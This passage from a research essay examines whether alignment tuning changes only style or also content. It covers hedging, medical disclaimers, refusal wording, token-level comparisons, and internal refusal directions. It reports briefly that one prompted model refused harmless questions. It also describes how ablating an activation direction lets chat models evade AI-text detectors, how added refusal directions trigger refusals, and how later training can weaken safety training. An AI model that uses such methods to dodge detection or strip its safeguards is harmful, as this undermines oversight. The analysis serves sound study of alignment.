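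In a specialized field, hedging may be unrelated to whether an answer is correct. *MRI-Eval* (2026) found no relationship between hedging and errors in 5,460 answers about the physics and operation of MRI scanners.

Perhaps models use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "perhaps" means high confidence in one model and low confidence in another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models. For each sentence in an answer, they had the model answer the question again K times and calculated

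confidence = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict the sentence) / K.

They then averaged this for each hedge. Within one set of questions, a hedge's average predicted a sentence's confidence fairly well, typically with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The order of the hedges, from most to least confident, at first looked stable across tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders was 0.88. But this included sentences with no hedge as a category of their own, and without them the correlation fell to 0.27. Most of the other models they report on showed a similar drop. A reader can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from the choice between "likely" and "possibly". (This experiment measures whether hedges match the model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong.)

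Hedges can match accuracy more closely when a system has to state what it believes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system based on Qwen whose "as far as I know" claims were right 80 percent of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 42 percent when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28 percent when it was unsure, but two-thirds of its answers contained no such phrase. Adding more hedges is not enough by itself. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a baseline that produced hedged answers improved calibration only slightly and inconsistently.

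Training aimed at calibration works much better. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5 to 35.8 percent). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that rewarding calibration as well as correctness gave far better calibration than ordinary RLVR at similar accuracy. The first paper suggests that the model already had information about its own reliability and learned to put it into words. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the training changes content, because a reader who learns that an answer is probably wrong has learned something about the world. A hedge that appears equally often on right and wrong answers doesn't give the reader this information, so it is closer to style. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by counting hedges unless they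 also know which answers were correct.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked chat models 500 medical questions three times each in early 2025. They counted statements such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and grouped the models by year:

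| Year of the models | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did become less common, but the yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The starting figure comes from a single model, and about 60 percent of that model's disclaimers were on mental health questions. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a disclaimer rate of 57.2 percent. If that year's figure is a simple average, as the 2023 and 2025 figures are, the other eight models averaged only about 1.3 percent. Most developers had apparently dropped these disclaimers by 2024.

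Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 27 percent of its answers about mammograms, 69 percent about chest X-rays and 26 percent about skin images. The average for the four 2025 models is about 10 percent, roughly half the 2023 figure.

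Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't describe the model's limits. Their results therefore don't show whether chat models still give that advice, which is more likely than a disclaimer to affect what a reader does. A model could stop writing "I'm not a doctor" and still recommend seeing one just as often as before.

Models may also adapt their warnings about risk to the audience less than register theory would predict. A pharmacologist needs fewer warnings than a patient. But when Sadi and colleagues had users introduce themselves as physicians or researchers and ask questions such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, the models included safety caveats no less often.

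### The wording of refusals

The typical refusal has changed since the "I'm sorry, but I can't" of early chat models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the 3,200 replies with GPT-5.5, after checking its judgments against human ones. They first recorded whether each reply did what the user had asked, because some replies contain a refusal followed by the requested help. They then classified the reason for each refusal and its phrasing.

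The models declined 77 percent of the requests. In 90 percent of these refusals they stated that they wouldn't help, and the classification found no hedges. They gave an ethical reason in 70 percent of refusals and no reason in 23 percent, and rarely cited their rules or a lack of ability. In many refusals they criticized the request, including about 40 percent of those in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidelines recommend avoiding judgment. They offered to help with something else in 55 percent of all refusals and gave some other useful information in 39 percent.

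OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0 to 4 percent. Other companies' models vary more. Qwen3-32B apologized in 61 percent of its refusals, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 14 percent.

An apology and a refusal are easy to separate in an invented example. Someone asks a chat model to write a fake doctor's note to get out of work:

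| | Refuses | Helps |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | "No. I can't write that." | "Here's the note." |
| Apologetic | "I'm sorry you're having a hard week, but I can't write a doctor's note." | "I'm sorry you're having a hard week. Here's the note." |

The two refusals differ in length, warmth and grammar, but both leave the user without a note. The two apologetic replies begin with the same words, but only one includes a note that would fool an employer. Whether to write the note is a question of content, separate from choices of register such as whether to apologize. Content and register can also change independently inside a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different adjustments to a model's internal activity produced different kinds of refusal.

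Some of what accompanies a refusal, however, is content rather than register. "It would be dishonest" and "my guidelines don't allow it" are different claims about why the model declines. An offer to draft an honest email to the employer is also content, since the user could send the email.

Many automatic counts of refusals rely on wording alone. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) searched the beginnings of replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "it is not ethical". That list would count both apologetic replies in the doctor's note example as refusals, including the one that supplies the note. It would also miss a newer model's refusal that opens with "I won't write that". A count based on such a list can therefore change when models phrase their refusals differently, even if they refuse just as often.

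## Can wording be separated from content?

A phrase such as "I'm sorry" is a poor test for refusals because it can introduce either a refusal or the requested help. The token comparisons behind the style view have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues found that only 5 to 7 percent of the tokens in a chat model's answers fell outside the base model's top three predictions, and that many of these were discourse markers and other common words. This would show that tuning leaves the content of the answers untouched only if the other words would have appeared without the few that changed, and if a common word couldn't determine what an answer claims.

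### Agreeing with text already written

In the test that Lin and colleagues used, the base model predicts each next token of the chat model's answer from the tokens before it. The test therefore shows whether the base model's prediction matches the chat model's token at each step, but not whether the base model would have written the same answer on its own.

Suppose someone asks whether to pay off a student loan early, and the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3. The chat model writes "No, because the interest rate is low and you may need the savings." Given "No" as the first word, the base model might well rank every remaining word first. The test would then record one marginal position and no shifted ones, even though the chat model gave the opposite of the base model's usual advice.

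Lin and colleagues knew that earlier text affects what a model writes next, and they count this in favor of their view. They report that the base model could answer a question fluently once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". That opening contains no facts, so the result supports their view well. The "No" in the loan example doesn't offer the same support, because it is the answer.

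The same doubt applies to the fading of the shifts later in an answer. Yang and colleagues found that the text already written narrows what is likely to come next, even without tuning.

### How small differences add up

Per-token comparisons can still measure how far apart two models are over a whole answer, provided that one adds the differences up. Call the chat model P and the base model Q. Each model's probability of a complete answer y is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it:

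P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for any one answer

ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = Σₜ ln [P(yₜ | earlier tokens) / Q(yₜ | earlier tokens)].

Now average both sides over all the answers that the chat model might write. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two models over whole answers. On the right, the average at each position is the KL divergence between the two predictions for the next token, averaged over the texts that could come before it:

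D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[D(P(· | earlier tokens) ‖ Q(· | earlier tokens))].

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and *Sparse but Critical* includes a proof. The earlier tokens in the formula come from the chat model, as in the test by Lin and colleagues, so using the chat model's own text is the right way to compute this total. But a small share of changed positions does not necessarily mean a small difference between the answers.

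Here is an invented example. A chat model writes an answer of 300 tokens, and 6 percent of them, or 18, are at shifted positions. At each of these, the chat model gave its token a probability of 0.9, and the base model gave the same token 0.05. Together, these positions contribute

18 × ln(0.9 / 0.05) ≈ 18 × 2.89 ≈ 52.

They alone make the answer about e⁵² times less likely to come from the base model, or roughly 4 × 10²² times. Even if the models agreed perfectly on the other 94 percent of the tokens, the base model would practically never write this answer. (The figure of 52 belongs to one answer. The divergence D is the average of such figures.)

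The other 282 tokens can also add to the difference, because a position counts as unshifted when both models rank the same token first, even if they give it different probabilities. If the chat model gave each of these tokens a probability of 0.99 and the base model gave it 0.90, they would add 282 × ln(1.1) ≈ 27, none of which would show up in a count of shifted positions.

A huge total doesn't show that the content changed, however. The base model might give the same advice every time in other words. To separate the two, one can apply the chain rule again, treating the content of an answer as the first choice and its wording as the second:

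total divergence = divergence in content + average divergence in wording, given the content.

In the invented example, all 52 units could belong to the second term. The first term can be small even when the content changes completely. If a base model says yes to a question 99 percent of the time and the chat model says yes 1 percent of the time, the divergence in content is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5,

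which is less than two of the shifted tokens contribute. So neither a small share of changed tokens nor a large total divergence reveals how much the content has changed. To find out, researchers have to let each model write its own answers and then classify what the answers claim, as Bhatia and colleagues did with stances.

### A few words from a smaller model

Another way to test the influence of small words is to supply them and see what the model writes next. In *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes answers with occasional help from a small chat model. When the base model's most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, the chat model supplies one word, and the base model continues from there.

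The method relies on base models' tendency to be unsure where tuning changes the token. When Fei and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on mathematics problems, the base model's confidence fell below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included over 80 percent of the positions where tuning changed the token.

They tested three model families on 11 sets of questions about mathematics, common sense, simple symbol puzzles and general knowledge. The average accuracy was as follows:

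| Family (large and small model) | Large base model | Small chat model | Large base model with the small model's words | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

In most cases the small model supplied about 10 percent of the tokens, but about 5 percent with Gemma 2. Most of these tokens were openings, list numbers and transitions, such as "Great", "1." and "Here".

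These words changed the content of the answers. In one problem, Doxa ate one slice of an apple, her sister ate one more than she did, and her brother ate one more than the sister. Llama-2-70B alone added 1 + 1 + 1 and got 3. With the small model's help, the answer began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached 6. Asked whether forcing people to change their passwords regularly improves security, the base model called it a waste of time and money. The assisted answer also said that it doesn't help, but gave reasons and recommended unique passwords and two-factor authentication.

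Comparing against the base models' scores overstates the gain. Gemma 2 27B's score of 12.4 percent probably includes many outputs that never answered the question, so some of the improvement comes from producing an answer at all. The small model also determines when the answer ends. Each time it takes over, it drafts a few words ahead, and if the draft finishes the answer, the method keeps the whole draft. The small model may therefore sometimes write the conclusion as well as the transitions.

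A stylistic cue can also make the content worse. When Fei and colleagues tried the URIAL prompt on OLMo, the model refused harmless questions as unsafe and answered none of the questions in a coin-flip puzzle correctly.

### Uncertain words as forks

The words that Fei and colleagues supplied came at points where the base model was uncertain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how common such points are in mathematical reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy, or uncertainty, of its next-token prediction at more than a million positions. At about half of them, the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a coin toss (0.693).

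The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "wait", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Word endings and fragments of code and formulas had the lowest. "However" and "thus" both count as conjuncts in a register analysis, but in a solution the choice between them can determine whether the next sentence objects to the previous step or builds on it. Wang and colleagues call such positions forks.

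They then trained models with RLVR but let only the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens contribute to each update. Compared with training on all tokens, this made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and helped larger ones. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 percentage points higher than it did with all tokens on the 2024 AIME problems and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 ones. Training on only the other 80 percent gave much worse results.

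This is good evidence that the uncertain tokens provide most of the useful training signal. But training may also have changed the other tokens, because every update alters parameters that the model uses at all positions. The result also comes from mathematics, where a reasoning error shows up in the final answer, so "however" may have less influence in a paragraph about running shoes.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* compares a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models that don't reason at length, and finds that many of their disagreements come at the beginnings of sentences. Their top choices for the next token differed about 40 percent of the time at the start of a sentence, but only about 15 percent of the time a few tokens later. The differences typically involved words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Over a whole answer, disagreement fell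 to about 20 percent of positions and then rose to about 30 percent, whereas in ordinary chat models it kept falling. When the large model wrote the first few words of each sentence and a smaller model finished it, the pair kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance. Some of the disagreement must come from the difference in size rather than from training in reasoning.

### Tokens shifted by examples and by rewards

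If the number of changed tokens measured how much a model had learned, supervised fine-tuning should usually have a larger effect than RLVR. *The Imitation Game* trained models in both ways on reasoning problems and sorted the tokens of their answers by the categories that Lin and colleagues introduced:

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLVR (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 78.9% | 95.1% |
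| Marginal | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Shifted | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Typical shifted words | "requested", "allowed", "algorithm", "grid" | "count", "sum", "operation", "determined" |

GRPO shifted about two tokens in a thousand, yet it improved the models more on most tests. On the paper's own reasoning test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.2 percent to 52.2 percent with GRPO, but only to 44.5 percent with supervised fine-tuning. (The comparison is with each model before this extra training, and at least one of the starting models had already learned to reason from another model's answers.)

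*Sparse but Critical* found the same contrast with Qwen2.5-32B. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's predictions throughout an answer, while RLVR changed them mostly near the beginning and, to a lesser extent, the end. Supervised fine-tuning also promoted more tokens that the base model had given a low probability. One reason may be that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict someone else's sentences, down to the choice of synonyms, while RLVR starts from the model's own attempts and rewards the ones that end in a correct answer.

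The same researchers tested directly whether the few changed tokens matter. They let the base model solve AIME problems but took the next token from the RLVR-trained model wherever the two predictions differed by more than a set amount. Then they did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The results for a conservative RLVR method, SimpleRL, and a less constrained one, DAPO, were these:

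| Problems and method | Base model alone | With trained model's tokens | Tokens replaced per answer | Trained model alone | With base model's tokens | Tokens replaced per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| 2024, DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% | over 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% | under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
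| 2025, DAPO | 5.0% | over 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

Replacing 29 tokens with the base model's choices erased the conservative method's entire gain on the 2024 problems. Accuracy fell gradually with each replacement, so no single token was responsible. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context, and some meant the same as the ones they replaced, but they still led to incorrect solutions.

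Sorting tokens into style and content is difficult. The positions where the two models differed greatly often held common function words and reasoning words, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at these positions, but the models agreed at the great majority of its occurrences, so a list of stylistic words can't identify the occurrences where they differ.

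The threshold for counting a position as shifted is also a problem, because the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three even where the two models' predictions differed clearly. Lin and colleagues would have classed most of these positions as marginal or unshifted, including many that decided whether the solution was right.

### The reply: the base model already knew

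Defenders of the style view can accept all of this and use it to support their own position. If "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" is enough to make a base model solve a problem, the model must already have been able to do the arithmetic, since the sentence did not teach it. On this view, tuning only makes the model more likely to begin in a way that leads to a solution. The factor of e⁵² then shows how rarely the base model answers this way unaided, but not that it lacks the ability to do so.

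The best evidence for this reply comes from mixing model families. Fei and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat supply words to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. On GSM8K, the chat model alone solved 25.5 percent of the problems and the base model 6.7 percent, but together they solved 65.3 percent. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, Gemma's 27B base model scored 6.7 percent and its 2B chat model 4.7 percent, but the combination scored 86 percent. The small chat models could hardly have supplied answers they couldn't find alone. Using a larger chat model to supply the words made little difference, while using a larger base model helped a lot.

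The exchange of tokens in *Sparse but Critical* is weaker evidence, because there the model that supplies the tokens can often solve the problem. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify. Thirty-eight choices, each between two plausible tokens, could carry up to 38 bits. A small number of tokens can therefore provide a lot of help, even if none of them is the answer. The trained model's choices do favor the reply, because they were rarely far-fetched. With DAPO, only about 5 percent of its first choices at the positions with large differences had a base probability below 0.01, and with SimpleRL almost none did.

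Wang and colleagues found similar continuity in the forks, the positions where a model is most uncertain. After RLVR, over 86 percent of these positions were the same as in the base model.

Some results support the reply less well. Lake and colleagues got a base model to produce answers much like a chat model's, but they had to give it a summary of each answer, which is far more help than "Sure". Fei and colleagues tested complicated, multi-part instructions only in a preliminary way and did not thoroughly evaluate whether their method can reconcile diverse human values. They also note that newer post-training often aims to improve mathematics and coding directly.

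At most, the reply shows what a base model can write. A base model may be able to recommend either paying off a loan or keeping the money in savings. If tuning changes which recommendation it usually gives, the content of its answers has changed, although its knowledge has not.

### Which sense of "superficial" survives

Alignment fine-tuning can reasonably be called "superficial" in that much of a chat model's ability comes from its base model. In the models tested, a short prompt, a few supplied words or a small set of changed tokens could often bring out abilities the base model already had. This is close to the version of the superficial alignment hypothesis that Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend, in which a pretrained model needs only a little more information to do well. The description has limits, since the last gains in accuracy can take much more information, and further training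 can improve how a model combines facts.

Tuning also changes few token choices in many of these models, most clearly with RLVR. This doesn't show that tuning leaves content unchanged, because a few changed tokens can alter the answer to a mathematics problem or reverse a piece of advice.

Wording and content are easier to separate in whole answers than in single tokens. The rates of function words in an answer reveal little about its meaning, and they hardly matched people's judgments of meaning in the ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected. Two answers can contain the same number of "howevers" and recommend opposite things. But at a given point in an answer, writing "however" instead of "thus" may change what the model goes on to recommend.

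## What the text can show about how deep alignment goes

Comparing whole answers can show whether tuning changed what a model recommends. People who ask how deep alignment goes often want to know more than that, such as whether a model would still refuse dangerous requests after someone trained it further, or whether it behaves as well as it talks. "Deep" has at least four meanings here:

| Meaning of "deep" | Question | How to measure it | Can register analysis measure it? |
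|---|---|---|---|
| Extent in the text | How much of the writing changed? | Compare features of base and chat output | Yes, for wording |
| Extent inside the network | How much of the model's processing changed? | Compare the models' internal activity | No |
| Durability | Does the change survive further training or unusual input? | Repeat the same test afterwards | Only for the style |
| Conduct | Do the model's actions change along with its words? | Record what the model does | No |

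Fine-tuning can have a deep effect on a model's text and a shallow one on its conduct, or the reverse. Training a model to open every reply with "I'd be happy to look into that" would change its text a great deal without changing its conduct. Training that stopped a model from deleting files without permission would change its conduct but could leave every Biber feature at the same rate.

### Detectors as measuring instruments

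In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) sought to link changes in the text with changes inside the network. They took 500 openings of human texts (scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles) and compared each human continuation with one by a base model and one by its chat version, all of similar length.

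They first measured how much of each text also appears, word for word, in 3.5 terabytes of mostly pre-2023 writing. For each of the N words in a text, they found ℓᵢ, the length of the longest run of words that starts there and also occurs in the collection. The average is

overlap density = (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ.

| Kind of text | Human | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
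| Short fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The chat models were farthest from existing human writing in all five kinds of text. The human overlap scores are probably too high, because the collection includes some of the human texts' sources, such as the website that supplied the college essays. The base models may also have had an advantage, because they received 75 to 100 tokens of the original text, while the chat models received a task description and the first 50 tokens. A base model that recites part of an article from memory scores high on overlap, regardless of its own style.

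The other measure was how often commercial and open-source detectors flagged a text as machine-written. Pangram, the most accurate of them, flagged 9.2 percent of texts from the base models and 98.5 percent of texts from the chat models. GPTZero flagged 2.9 and 84.5 percent, respectively.

Both kinds of text come from machines, so Pangram evidently responds to something that chat models' texts have and base models' texts mostly lack. Base models' texts still differ from human writing, since Reinhart and colleagues could usually recognize them by their Biber features. Pangram's makers presumably trained it mainly on chat models' output, since that is what most customers want to catch. It is therefore better to treat Pangram as a gauge of chat style than as a test for machine writing in general.

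A detector gives a single score and doesn't show which features produced it, whereas Biber's method gives a rate for each feature. Pangram also flagged at least 97 percent of the texts from ten of the 11 chat models in the main experiment, so its scores can't show which of these ten has the strongest chat style. Detectors vary in accuracy too. In a test on human and chat-model texts, Pangram was right 98 percent of the time, GPTZero 91 percent and RAIDAR, an open-source detector, only 54 percent. (The paper puts Pangram's accuracy on scientific abstracts at only 60 percent, which fits the overall figure only if abstracts made up a small part of the test.) Anand and colleagues observe that the more accurate detectors found larger gaps between base and chat models. This is partly inevitable, because a detector that misses chat text can't show a large gap.

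The prompts explain some of the difference, since only the chat models received a chat template. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain text, the chat versions' detection rates were still higher, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma therefore seems to keep almost all of its chat style when the prompt is unfamiliar, while Qwen's chat style probably depends more on the template.

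### Subtracting the average difference

Anand and colleagues then looked for the source of this style inside the models. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer uses and adds to. Their method, PASTA (Post-training Alignment Signature Targeted Ablation), works on this list and leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

1. The base and chat models continue 25 openings, and the researchers record the list for every token that the models write.
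2. At each layer, they average the lists for each model and subtract the base average from the chat average. They scale the result to a length of 1 and call it v.
3. While the chat model writes, they remove from each list x the part that points in the direction of v: x′ = x − (x · v)v.
4. They try the v from each layer and keep the one that lowers Pangram's detection rate the most.

If the list had only two numbers, x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) would give x′ = (0, 4). The real lists contain thousands of numbers, so the method removes one direction out of thousands.

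They tested the chosen direction on 500 other openings:

| Chat model | Flagged by Pangram before | Flagged by Pangram after | Change on Binoculars (points) | Change on ImBD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0% | 2.0% | −20.8 | −45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.2% | 2.6% | −58.8 | −47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.8% | 4.0% | −32.6 | −35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.0% | 9.3% | −10.8 | −87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 11.4% | −26.0 | −14.4 |
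| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.4% | 22.5% | −47.0 | −40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 26.6% | −26.4 | −24.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | 62.6% | −42.9 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | 89.4% | −3.8 | −29.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 99.0% | 93.0% | +8.5 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.6% | 89.8% | +12.2 | −2.4 |

In seven of the 11 models, Pangram's rate fell by 73 to 98 points. Removing a random direction instead lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points in the four models tested, so an arbitrary disturbance to the network doesn't explain the drop.

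Pangram's figures are a best case, because the layer was also chosen using Pangram. Binoculars and ImBD, two open-source detectors, mostly showed smaller drops. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5 7B, with the direction chosen using Pangram, Pangram still flagged 14 percent of texts and Binoculars flagged 71 percent. With the direction chosen using Binoculars, Pangram flagged 98 percent and Binoculars flagged 42 percent. The two detectors evidently respond to different parts of the chat style, and one direction does not contain all of it.

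The direction also contains more than style. The models wrote the two sets of texts in response to different prompts, so subtracting their averages captures any consistent difference between the sets, including differences in quality.

### Does the model stay helpful?

Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare texts by the base model, the chat model and the altered chat model, rating each from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance, which includes following the instructions. The chat models beat the base models by 1.69 points on fluency and 2.82 on relevance. The altered models beat the base models by 0.81 and 2.22 points, so they kept about half of the gain in fluency and nearly four-fifths of the gain in relevance. One of the researchers also rated 60 pairs without knowing their source, and the results pointed the same way. The average may understate the damage in models where the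 removal works, because one of the five models compared was OLMo 3, whose style hardly changed in the main experiment.

Many of the altered texts were plainer, with fewer rhetorical phrases and less formatting, but others got worse. Llama's chat version wrote an essay on traditional Chinese values in fluent academic prose. The altered text stayed on the same topic but had phrases such as "that's change", and its fluency rating fell from 5 to 2.

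These ratings measure whether a text is readable and does what the prompt asked, which is only one part of helpfulness. They don't show whether the altered models still refuse dangerous requests or answer factual questions correctly. Tests of those abilities would be the most useful for judging how deep alignment goes. If the models lost their refusals along with the chat style, the two would depend at least partly on the same internal direction. If the models still refused, someone could remove much of the style without weakening that part of the safety training.

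### Why it hardly worked on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama chat model come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the average difference lowered Pangram's rate by 73 points in Meta's model and by 6 in Tülu 3, so the explanation must lie in the tuning. Anand and colleagues also tested earlier versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Averaged over the five kinds of text, Pangram's rate changed as follows when they removed the direction:

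| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | −43 points | −3 points | −6 points |
| OLMo 3 | +5 points | −5 points | −6 points |

They conclude that the removable part of the style is generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning. That is true of Tülu 3, but in OLMo 3 removing that part made the fine-tuned version slightly easier to detect.

A small change here doesn't mean that the model has little chat style, since Pangram still flagged 93 percent of Tülu 3's altered texts. Preference training may have spread the style over several directions, or the average difference may mostly reflect something else. The directions from Meta's chat model and the three Tülu versions were much alike. When Anand and colleagues compared them by the meanings of the words they favor, the similarities ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Yet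 subtracting these similar directions removed most of what Pangram detects in one model and almost none of it in another. PASTA is therefore a poor measure of depth. It can show that part of the style has a simple form inside the network, but when it fails, the style could be more deeply embedded or just harder to capture with an average.

### What tuning changes inside the network

Researchers have also compared base and chat models internally without starting from style. In an early example, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning helps a model recognize which part of a prompt is the instruction and keep its answer tied to that part. Tuning also leads the attention heads, which relate words to one another, to capture more relationships involving instruction verbs. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token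 separately, tuning shifts knowledge from pretraining toward users' tasks. These changes go beyond tone of voice, although they still build on what the base model knew.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and chat models on knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Researchers looked for where Llama's base and chat versions store knowledge by having them judge sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" true or false. While the model processed a false sentence, they replaced its internal numbers at one word and one layer with those from the paired true sentence. If this moved the judgment toward "true", that place held relevant knowledge. The maps of these places were nearly identical for the two versions, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on seven sets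 of statements. Copying numbers from the base model into the chat model also worked almost every time, but copying from the chat model into the base model often failed. The chat model could still use the base model's way of representing facts, but it had apparently developed new ways as well.

To study truthfulness, Du and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity on true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. The resulting direction hardly differed between versions of the model. On six sets of statements, a classifier trained on the base model's activity identified which statements the chat model was processing as true with accuracy within 4 points of a classifier trained on the chat model itself.

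Refusal was different. They calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and added it to the chat model's activity while it answered harmless requests. With its own direction added, Llama's chat version refused all of them. With the base model's direction, it refused 8 percent. But the change was not complete, because the base model's direction made another version of Llama, which had only gone through supervised fine-tuning at the Allen Institute for AI, refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. (The counts rely on opening phrases such as "I can't", with the weaknesses that any such list has.)

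Tuning makes models overconfident, but Du and colleagues did not find the cause when they compared models before and after tuning. The neurons that make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first were largely the same, so the change in confidence must come from somewhere else.

In these tests, tuning left the models' representations of simple facts mostly unchanged and altered their representations of refusal much more. However, the statements were short and unambiguous, and the models only had to label them. A tuned model may represent truth as it did before and still tell a user something false.

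Even the change in refusal may consist largely of using old concepts in new situations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many "features". Each feature tends to stand for a recognizable concept, such as Python programming, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers trained the autoencoders on six base models, with 65,536 features at each layer they studied, and then applied them to the chat versions. The features described the chat models' activity only about 7 to 8 percent less well. But where the activity of a base model and its chat version differed most, many of the active features were different. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that tuning changes when existing features become active more than it creates new ones.

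Their test case was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, and found that only five of these were among the top 64 in the base model. They then combined the chat model's 64 features into an approximate refusal direction. When they added this direction while the chat model answered harmless requests, it refused about half of them. A direction made from the base model's 64 features caused refusals less than 5 percent of the time.

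This supports the idea that tuning connects existing concepts to a new response, but it is weaker evidence that tuning adds nothing new. The combined features accounted for only about a quarter of the actual refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could include something new. An autoencoder trained on a base model also can only describe things in terms of that model's features. Galichin and colleagues cite other studies in which researchers trained autoencoders on both the base and chat models, or on the difference between them, and found features specific to the chat model.

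The refusal features came from a middle layer of the network. Chen and colleagues had shown that correcting the last matrix could be enough to make a base model refuse, but the companies' own training evidently changes more than the last step. A refusal that a shallow change could produce may still come from a deeper one, and its text can look the same either way.

### Durability and conduct

Researchers have found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and that later training can weaken it. Register analysis can test whether the style weakens as easily, by counting the same features before and after the later training. But it can't replace a safety test, because a model might keep its headings and measured tone while starting to answer requests it used to refuse.

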